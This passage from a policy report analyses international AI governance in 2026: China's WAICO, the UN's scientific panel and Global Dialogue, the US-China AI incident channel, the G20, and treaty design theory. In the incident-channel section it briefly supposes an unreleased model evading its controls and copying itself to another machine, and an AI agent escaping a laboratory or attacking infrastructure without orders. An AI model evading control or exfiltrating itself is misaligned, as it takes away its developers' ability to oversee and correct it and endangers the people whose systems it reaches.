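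| Outside the G20 and not consulted | Algeria, Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Senegal, Serbia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Zambia | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |

Of the seven G20 countries missing from the White House list, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement and are not in GPAI, while Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are in GPAI and have not signed. Being left off the list in 2023 therefore wasn't enough on its own to push a country towards China's organisation. The three that have not signed already belonged to another body or were about to join one.

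Thirteen African states have signed up to WAICO, far more than have joined any of the three forums in the 2023 coalition. GPAI has one African member, and the G7's Hiroshima Process Friends Group had three in October 2025. By elimination, 28 of WAICO's 37 signatories appear to have been among the 118 countries that, in the UN's 2024 count, were party to none of seven major AI initiatives. About 90 of the 118 have not signed.

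SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. UN figures suggest a lower population share of about 40%, or 3.3 billion people, more than two-fifths of them in China. The 20 countries on the White House list had 34% of the world's population, more than half of it in India. Each group's claim to represent the world therefore depends heavily on one very large country that the other group lacks.

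India is the most important developing country that has not signed. Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not signed either. No European Union member has signed, and Magliveras expects the EU to stay out because it already has its own binding AI law. Serbia and Georgia could later find themselves in an awkward position because both are EU candidates and would have to apply that law if they joined.

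### What WAICO has done since July

WAICO has gained signatures since its launch but has not visibly begun work. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records the eight new signatures on 30 and 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers to sign, and the other six governments had their diplomats in China sign. In early August, SESEC reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance.

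No government seems to have announced a ratification of the WAICO agreement by early December 2026, and signatures alone do not bring it into force. It is therefore premature to call the 37 signatories "members", as SESEC does, or the first 29 "founding members", as the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) does. WAICO has a headquarters city and a strong sponsor, but it does not yet appear to have a chair, a budget or a programme of its own.

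The concrete offers so far come from China rather than from WAICO. The day after the signing, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with groups including the African Union, the Arab League and the Southeast Asian association ASEAN. He also promised to help 30 countries use Mazu, a Chinese early-warning system for dangerous weather, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

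A weather warning system could save lives in a country that lacks one, whatever China's motives. The 5,000 training places come to only about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. China did not need to found an organisation to make any of these offers, and it can withdraw them without asking the Council.

The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference. That is several times the number of founders. Some governments attended without signing, including Thailand's, which was represented by its prime minister. Some may be waiting to see what membership costs and who runs the Secretariat.

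### How the UN got a panel and a dialogue

The General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, a little over three months before the Chinese one. The United States drafted it, more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. It supported "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and asked governments to help poorer countries benefit from the technology. The United States and China supported each other's resolutions. They could do so partly because neither required anyone to do much.

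In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future. In it, they committed to creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. Russia tried at the last moment to add a clause to the Pact against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs. Congo (Brazzaville), which later joined Russia in founding WAICO, moved that the General Assembly not consider the clause, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions.

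Negotiators took almost another year to settle the details. On 26 August 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or employer. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, but do not prescribe policy. Governments and others discuss the results at the annual Dialogue. The panel's work resembles the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley Park, but it also covers the benefits of AI, and the Assembly appoints the panel's members.

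Developing countries accepted the terms with some reluctance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. Its delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected serious help with capacity building and a meaningful part in AI processes. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, was pleased that the panel would be scientifically independent and that companies, academics and civil society could join the Dialogue.

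The United States did not ask for a vote on the AI resolution that day, although it asked for one on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. Since the American delegation was willing to vote alone, it evidently did not consider the panel worth opposing in August 2025.

### The American objection and the Ukrainian abstention

Six months later the United States changed its approach. When the Assembly met in February 2026 to appoint the 40 experts the Secretary-General had recommended, the American delegate requested a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Seventy-two of the 193 member states did not vote.

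The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the American delegate's reasons for opposing the panel. She registered a "strong objection" to it "as currently constituted" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and said it should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

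This misdescribes the panel's powers, because forty scientists who summarise published research can't regulate or stifle anything. But an administration that rejects global governance of AI has some reason to worry about where the panel might lead, and to object early. Supporters of global rules hope that a shared account of the evidence will make agreement easier, and Magliveras raises the possibility that the panel could one day draft a legal instrument.

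The delegate opened her statement with the words "With sovereignty in mind". China also invokes sovereignty in its AI proposals, but it sees a UN forum as a way to protect countries from rules written by a few Western governments. The Trump administration sees the UN itself as a threat to a country's freedom to set its own rules, and the United States needs the protection of a large forum much less than most countries do.

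America's closest partners did not follow it. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Britain's representative supported the panel but urged the experts to publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, since governments would ignore a panel they did not trust. China's representative wanted capacity building to be a "core issue" in the panel's work, which could shift its attention from studying dangerous capabilities towards development.

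Ukraine objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated, not to the UN's mandate. Its representative supported the panel and had joined the EU's statement welcoming it, but expressed "serious reservations" about the nominee. The representative said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". The bank was probably Sberbank.

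The objection is partly fair, but the panel has 39 other members, and AI experts often have ties to companies or governments that gain from AI. A rule requiring experts to disclose their interests and not work on passages those interests affect would address the problem better than excluding one nationality. Published procedures of the kind Britain requested could include such a rule.

### The panel's first report

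The panel presented its first report in New York on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. The experts wrote the report in three months and called it preliminary. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The main finding of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026) is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people can measure or govern them. It also covers how AI affects different areas of life, and ends with gaps in the evidence and next steps. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the 59-page report describes the potential for unprecedented advances in science, health care, education, agriculture and productivity. But it warns that countries will not share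 these gains fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills, governance and cooperation.

IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reports a related warning that countries without scientific evidence to guide their policies will fall further behind. This applies most to governments outside the main Western forums. Lesotho and Dominica, for example, have no equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute to tell them what a new model can do, so a free summary from scientists whom no single government selected may be the best advice they can get.

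The co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded. A commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai makes a similar point, and says the report is valuable mainly because experts from different countries agreed so quickly on several core issues. It is mildly encouraging that Chinese and Canadian readers praise the report for the same reason. But three months is too short to produce much more than a summary, and neither the United States nor China has to act on it.

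### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It is the first regular UN meeting for all governments that deals only with AI governance. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says that at the event, "for the first time, every country has a seat at the table of AI". This is not strictly true, because all 193 member states could already take part in the Assembly's AI resolutions, and UNESCO's members had agreed on a text about AI ethics in 2021.

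The organisers proposed broad themes, including the social and economic effects of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, and safe and trustworthy systems. The theme on rich and poor countries covers help with high-performance computing, which the G7 code leaves out. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, above all for children. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke about sexual deepfakes, most of which target women and girls. Participants called for moving from abstract ethics to practical steps, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

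Delegates could not have negotiated much on so many subjects in two days, and the Assembly had set up the Dialogue for discussion anyway. They spoke more easily about children, deepfakes and the digital divide than about frontier AI, where the United States and China would have had to offer something. The next meeting is due in New York in May 2027, after the panel's second report.

A seat is also less useful to a government that can't prepare for the meeting. A small mission in Geneva may have a handful of diplomats who cover trade, health and human rights as well as AI. The panel's reports should help a little, and more than 30 of its members were expected in Geneva to answer questions.

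### Is WAICO a remedy for exclusion or a rival bloc?

China presents WAICO as a remedy. Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South" and an attempt to unite the international community, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The word "first" in the headline is exaggerated, because GPAI has brought governments together on AI since 2020, though as a partnership at the OECD rather than under its own treaty.

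The rules of entry support China's case. The table compares WAICO with GPAI and the UN's Dialogue.

| | WAICO | GPAI | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Any state the Council approves | States that adhere to the OECD AI Principles and have a suitable record | All UN member states |
| Can one member keep a state out? | No, if the others resort to a vote | Yes | No |
| African participants | 13 signatories | 1 member | All 54 states may attend |
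| United States | Not a signatory | Member | May attend, but objects to the forum |
| China | Signatory and host | Not a member | May attend, and supports the forum |

Guterres attended the signing and supported the idea the next day, calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His presence was valuable to China, which had founded an organisation outside the UN while saying the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. But WAICO had not begun work, so he was not judging how it would operate in practice. He also had reason to be polite to China, because the UN's panel and Dialogue need its support more while the United States opposes them.

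Critics see an attempt to replace Western rules with Chinese ones. Two months before the signing, Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argued that Beijing was moving from infrastructure and technical standards to a wider effort to remake the norms and institutions of AI governance. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, expect the spread of China's standards to make exports easier for Chinese developers and to increase costs and political difficulties for American ones.

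This argument is most convincing on technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body for former Soviet states, lists harmonising them first among WAICO's functions. If 37 countries adopted a Chinese standard for testing or labelling AI, a supplier from elsewhere would have to comply with it or lose sales. Most signatories have limited technology of their own, as SESEC notes, so China would probably write the first draft, as the G7 did with the Hiroshima code. WAICO has not adopted any standards yet.

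Some Chinese analysts also see two camps. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's study, which contrasts an open, development-focused path through WAICO with an American path of export controls and small exclusive groups. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine reached a similar view from the opposing side in *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*, which points out that Russia and Belarus are among WAICO's founders. Both the institute and the intelligence service have an interest in making the division look sharp.

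The list of signatories partly supports the idea of a bloc. All ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group led by China and Russia, have signed except India. Several other signatories, such as Cuba, Myanmar and Venezuela, have had poor relations with the United States for years. But 28 of the 37 signatories are outside the organisation, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, which hold competitive elections and have signed or endorsed texts alongside Western governments.

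At least 11 of the signatories also belong to a Western-led forum. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are members of GPAI, while Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia and Vietnam are in the Hiroshima Process Friends Group. Kenya is the most involved. It was consulted in 2023, signed the Bletchley Declaration and belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. These ties suggest that the governments do not see WAICO as one side in a contest.

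Kazakhstan openly intends to belong to both WAICO and GPAI. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai in July, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Ethiopia, which belonged to none of the Western forums, gave more modest reasons for joining WAICO. *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026) reports that the country's technology ministry cited its commitment to AI and stronger partnerships in the digital sector, and neither government spoke of choosing a side.

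The WAICO agreement does not seem to require members to choose between suppliers or forums. None of the provisions that Magliveras describes stops a member from buying American models, joining GPAI or applying the Hiroshima code. For a country such as Malaysia, it makes sense to accept training, equipment and influence from everyone who offers them. WAICO is therefore poorly suited to building a disciplined bloc, at least for now. It is better suited to addressing the lack of skills and technology than exclusion from decisions about frontier AI, because the governments and companies that make most of those decisions, apart from China's, are not in it.

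American policy could give governments more reason to work with China. Under the export rule of November 2026, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia need a licence for advanced American chips. Nothing suggests that the United States chose these countries because they signed the WAICO agreement, and the rule also covers Singapore and Thailand, which have not signed it. But a government that can no longer count on American chips has a practical reason to build ties with a Chinese supplier, and WAICO exists partly to introduce governments to such suppliers.

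## What have the United States and China agreed with each other and in the G20?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They have not publicly defined an incident or named the officials who will answer the line. The G20 includes all seven large economies missing from the White House list of July 2023, but the United States, which holds the G20 presidency in 2026, has argued against common AI rules there. Britain wants to reopen discussion of common rules when it takes over the presidency in 2027.

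### One meeting in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

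Each delegation explained how its government saw the risks of AI. The Americans, who had said beforehand that their export restrictions were not negotiable, raised China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese protested against the restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, set no date for a second round, and held none while Biden was in office. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons as leaders in Lima that November, but it did not revive the talks between officials.

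### The September agreement

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment at the Beijing meeting, and the AI dialogue and the incident channel at the Washington meeting.

The United States proposed the channel. On 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent suggested each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent described this as a way of communicating and did not propose a treaty. American officials reportedly also meant to raise AI-directed cyberattacks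 and the misuse of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

Greer kept controls on chips and chip-making equipment out of the discussion, as Biden's officials had in Geneva. Li called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese summary listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal.

Trump sounded less keen than his Treasury secretary. On the day of the summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the agreement the following night. According to the passage quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI)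 Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026, and had agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents".

The White House announced that both leaders had also agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The dialogue's name therefore doesn't indicate whether it will deal with the most extreme risks.

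Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel by the next day, along with a separate plan to speed up work on military crisis communications. China has accepted that there should be a channel, but almost all the published details come from Washington.

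Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly set a limit on the dialogue, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He had told the New Delhi summit much the same in February. The administration evidently sees no contradiction between talking to China about AI risks and opposing international rules on them, and the two positions are consistent as long as the talks produce only information.

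### What the incident channel still lacks

Berkowitz noted that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union put much more in writing. Their 1963 memorandum on the hotline, a teleprinter link, specified the equipment and cable routes and required each government to ensure that messages reached its leader promptly. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

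The United States and China have published no equivalent definition for AI. The closest thing to one is the threshold of a national security event in Bessent's September proposal. Stan and Berkowitz both found that the White House had left it unclear whether China accepted that threshold.

A definition would be hard to write because AI incidents vary much more than nuclear ones. The channel would be most useful if an AI agent run by a Chinese company broke into an American electricity network without orders from Beijing, because a prompt warning could stop Washington from treating the accident as an act of war. Beijing would not report the same attack if a Chinese intelligence agency had ordered it.

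The hardest case is an incident that has done no damage. For example, an American developer might find that an unreleased model had evaded its controls and copied itself to another machine inside the company. Chinese developers building similar models would benefit from knowing this, perhaps more than from any other kind of alert. But by sharing it, the American government would reveal a security failure and a new capability to its main rival, and under Bessent's threshold it could decide that the incident did not qualify.

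Bessent may have a wider definition of an AI incident in mind. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. If every such attack counted, accusations could fill the channel and make it useless in an emergency. A narrow definition would prevent this but might exclude early warnings. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues had listed a common definition among the easier subjects for rivals to agree on, so the two countries may find this difference easier to settle than the others.

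Neither government has announced who will staff the line. Bessent and He, who led the September talks, are economic officials, and a finance ministry is an unusual place for a desk that must answer at any hour. The people on duty would need to understand a technical report about a model's behaviour and be able to reach someone with the authority to act. They would also need permission to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers, and China declined even though the equipment for the call existed.

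Neither side has announced a duty to reply to an alert, share technical data, shut down the model or help contain the damage. The recipient would also have no agreed way to check the message. A government could falsely describe a deliberate attack as an accident, or report a minor problem to see how the other side responds.

A bare warning from the other capital can still help an official who has to decide within an hour whether an attack is deliberate, even if the warning might be a lie. The channel also requires little of either government. Analysts told CBS News that the September summit brought no major breakthrough but was important because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. This seems a fair judgement of the channel, as long as the two governments settle how it works. By early December, there was no sign that it was operating.

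### Bessent's agenda for the dialogue

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

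The testing item is the most ambitious. China was not part of the Bletchley testing agreement, so an exchange of best practices would bring its government into discussions of testing for the first time. This would still be much less than joint testing, since officials can describe how they test for a dangerous ability without giving anyone access to a model.

Bessent was cautious, saying that both countries would need to deal with "new areas of risk management" as the technology advanced but should have "no illusions" about their differences. He was the member of the administration most invested in the dialogue, so his expectations are better evidence of what the Treasury wanted than of what Trump or Xi had approved.

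### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, three days after the United States tightened its chip restrictions. Trump warned that regulation could hamper AI innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that it had harmful elements that needed careful management.

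Trump then told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) treated this as an agreement to establish guardrails, but it also quotes Trump saying they "didn't get into the definition".

The White House does not seem to have published a fact sheet on Shenzhen like the one it issued in September, so the American column below relies on what Trump and Bessent told audiences and television interviewers. The Chinese column combines the official summary in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) with the Foreign Ministry's account, as EconoTimes describes it.

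| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" in Xi's remarks, "super intelligence" in Trump's |
| Guardrails | Both leaders favour "minimum guardrails", which they did not define | Not mentioned |
| Human control | Humans should be involved in military decisions | AI should always remain under human control |
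| Cooperation on risks | Both leaders have a strong interest in the subject | Xi called for closer communication and coordination on safety risks, and Trump called for cooperation |
| Dialogue | Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance it | Not mentioned |
| Incident channel | No progress reported | Not mentioned |
| Global rules | Trump opposes them | Not mentioned |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in the Chinese summary, and on the American side it comes from an interview. Neither government has published a text containing any guardrails, so they do not amount to an agreement. At most, Trump's position shifted slightly. In September he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and eight weeks later he accepted in principle that some limits would be useful.

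The two accounts come closest on human control, but the American version is narrower. Bessent was describing the understanding on military decisions, while Xi was talking about AI in general. Xi had said the same in Washington in September. His version could cover a company's autonomous research system as well as a missile, but it is also easier to accept because he did not explain what control would require of a Chinese developer.

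The difference over names is trivial in itself, but it shows how unreliable an announcement can be. The White House reported in September that both sides would use "super intelligence", yet two months later China's official English summary still described Xi as discussing "artificial intelligence".

These comparisons have limits, because governments use such summaries to emphasise what they want, and China's omission of the AI dialogue is not a denial. According to Xinhua, Xi and Trump also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include the dialogue. But the Chinese summary did mention drug control, the repatriation of illegal immigrants and telephone fraud, so Beijing would probably have mentioned the dialogue too if it had achieved something concrete that week.

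The leaders of the United States, China and Russia also met in Shenzhen that day. Their joint declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), covers UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. The leaders planned a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) called the declaration symbolic and noted that the nuclear dialogue had no timetable. The declaration would have been a natural place for Russia to join the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

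### Did the dialogue meet in November?

No public record shows a separate session of the dialogue in November 2026. Neither government has announced a date, a list of participants or a result, and the deadline the White House set has passed.

Whether "the next exchange" took place depends partly on what the White House meant by the phrase. In September The Korea Times took it to mean the Shenzhen summit itself. If so, the exchange took place, since Trump and Xi discussed AI there, and "next" would imply that the White House counted their Washington talks as the first. But Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which sounds more like preparation for later sessions between officials. Those officials may also have met in private.

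A conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for a working session. Trump and Xi had to cover trade, Taiwan, energy and AI in one meeting, and by Trump's account they did not discuss what their guardrails would be. Deciding who answers an alert, or comparing ways of testing a model, takes specialists and probably several days.

The choice of negotiators may be part of the difficulty. Diplomats and security officials held the Geneva talks, which were about AI. In 2026 AI became one item in a negotiation run by the officials responsible for tariffs, soybeans and rare earths. AI now has the attention of both leaders, which the Geneva talks never had, but a trade dispute could also delay the AI work. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects the tariff cuts and the tariff truce to be the main unresolved issues.

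### What everyone else would learn

The incident channel connects the United States and China, and its published terms do not require either government to warn other countries. An AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou could reach a bank in Brazil or a hospital in India within minutes. The two governments might be exchanging messages about it while those whose systems were under attack were still trying to work out what was happening.

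An incident could also begin in a third country. Several Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough computers can run and modify them. If a criminal group there used such a model to attack American companies, that country's government might know more about the attack than Beijing, but it has no access to the line. Britain has no access either, although its AI Security Institute has tested more frontier models than most governments have.

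Other countries have no say over the definition of an incident either. If the two powers define incidents as national security events, they could leave out harms that matter more elsewhere, such as an AI system disrupting food payments in a poor country. Once the United States and China had agreed on a definition, other countries would find it hard to change.

Defenders of the channel can reply that it has to start with the two countries most likely to need it. Bessent said in September that greater transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" was very important. Two governments can keep a message secret and respond quickly, which 193 governments could not. If a warning prevented a war between the two countries, others would benefit too, as they did from the Soviet-American hotline without being connected to it.

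This is a good argument for a private line between Washington and Beijing, but it does not explain why other countries should receive no warning. Nuclear safety has both a private channel and a wider duty to warn. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any country that a nuclear accident may physically affect. The Soviet-American agreements remained in force. A similar duty for AI could cover incidents that are spreading across borders and leave the most sensitive exchanges to the two powers, but somebody would have to propose it in a forum where other countries take part.

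### The G20 under an American presidency

The G20 looks like a suitable forum because the seven states absent from the 2023 coalition sit there with the United States and its main allies, and all of them endorsed its AI principles in 2019. It is also small enough for leaders to have a substantive discussion. But it works by consensus, has no permanent secretariat, and lets the country holding the presidency set much of the agenda.

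On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers issued a statement on national sovereignty in technology governance, the idea that each country should decide for itself how to govern technology. The statement fits the position of the United States, which had asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reported. China can also comfortably support the idea, because Beijing has long used sovereignty to defend its control of the internet at home.

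Sovereignty is compatible with common rules, because governments exercise it whenever they sign a treaty. But a country that wants to avoid a particular rule can still cite the statement in later negotiations. The statement is especially useful to a country with its own frontier developers. Indonesia or South Africa may be free to regulate AI as it likes, but it has little practical influence over a model that a company trains in San Francisco or Beijing.

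The American G20 presidency has also made the forum less inclusive. In November 2025, after a year of disputes over South Africa's domestic policies, Trump announced that the country would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami. If his administration has kept to this, South Africa is explicitly excluded from the G20's work on AI in 2026, whereas the White House list in 2023 only omitted it.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

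Britain will hold the presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it for an agreement on AI. In a statement on 30 November 2026 he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control. His proposed Manchester Compact has four principles:

- human oversight of AI
- disclosure of risks and incidents
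- independent checks
- beneficial use

Human oversight should be the easiest of the four to word in a way both powers accept. Xi has repeatedly asked for human control, and the Trump administration accepts it for military decisions. Beneficial use should also cause little disagreement, since it resembles the New Delhi Declaration and developing countries would want it in the text.

Britain could ask the United States and China to share with the other G20 members at least some of what they tell each other through the incident channel. This would partly answer the objection to a channel limited to two powers. Both would probably resist. The United States designed the channel for national security events, and governments rarely share information about such events with a group as large as the G20.

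Independent checks will be the hardest to agree on, because they imply that someone other than the developer, and possibly other than its government, can examine a model. In Seoul, China declined to sign a text with a much weaker reference to external evaluations, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation. Britain might get agreement on national checks, with each country choosing its own testers. That would fit the September statement on sovereignty, but foreign governments would have to rely on results they could not verify.

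Britain therefore depends heavily on two governments that it cannot pressure. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 can agree a text without the United States, as it did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when the other leaders adopted a declaration despite a US boycott of the summit. But a Manchester Compact without the United States would be worth far less, because most of the leading frontier developers would be outside it.

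Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. This could spare British companies from having to follow two sets of rules, but it could also delay regulation of developers in Britain until the United States and China agree on principles.

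## Is it better to start with a small group of states or with all of them?

It depends on how much the last states to join would weaken the rules, and on what they would do if left out. Small groups can often agree on stricter rules, but those rules don't cover the danger from states outside the group. For frontier AI, the number of founding states probably matters less than whether both the United States and China are among them, because those two countries have most of the leading developers.

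### Why more members can mean weaker rules

Political scientists describe a trade-off between breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of states in an agreement, and depth is how far the agreement makes them change their behaviour. In 1998 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the best-known version of the argument, which is that organisations that start with few members tend to end up deeper than those that start with many.

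*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) uses the example of eleven states that pollute the same body of water. Each state prefers a different level of pollution, and they vote on a single limit for everyone. The limit preferred by the state in the middle of the range wins, because a majority prefers it to any stricter or looser one. The middle state is the sixth-cleanest if all eleven join, but the third-cleanest if only the five cleanest join, so the smaller group sets a much stricter limit. This suggests starting with committed states and admitting others once they are willing to accept the stricter limit, though until then the six dirtiest states can pollute as much as they like.

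AI forums seem to fit this pattern only loosely. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), published a month before the organisation's founding, scores AI initiatives for breadth, from 0 for a club to 1 for a forum open to all. The Bletchley summit gets 0.60, Seoul 0.55 and the planned WAICO 1. The paper describes WAICO's approach as "accepting normative thinness as the price of breadth". But on a separate formality scale that runs to 5, the two summits score only 2, against 1 for WAICO. Formality is not the same as depth, and WAICO has since acquired a treaty, but the narrower forums had not gained much from being narrow.

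### Letting states accept different terms

Gilligan objects that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must accept the same limit. Suppose two states want clean water, while a third does not much care and wants to keep polluting. The third gains nothing if the other two pollute more, so they can keep strict limits and let it promise a smaller cut. All three are then better off than with no agreement.

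He works through a case with five states. Left alone, four would each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth would emit two, for a total of six.

| | No treaty | Treaty among the four cleaner states | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution from the four cleaner states | 4.00 | 1.47 | 0.84 |
| Pollution from the fifth state | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6.00 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

In the larger treaty, the fifth state cuts by only a third, but the other four cut more than they would without it because they get something in return.

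The argument is weakest in explaining why the fifth state would sign. That state would be better off outside the treaty, where it would get cleaner water without making any cuts itself. It signs in the model only because Gilligan assumes that one refusal stops the whole treaty and sends everyone back to negotiate. He admits that real treaties usually come into force without every relevant state.

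His argument also doesn't apply where a shared rule is the whole purpose, as with the euro. The United States and China need one definition of an AI incident for their channel to work, but they could test models to different standards.

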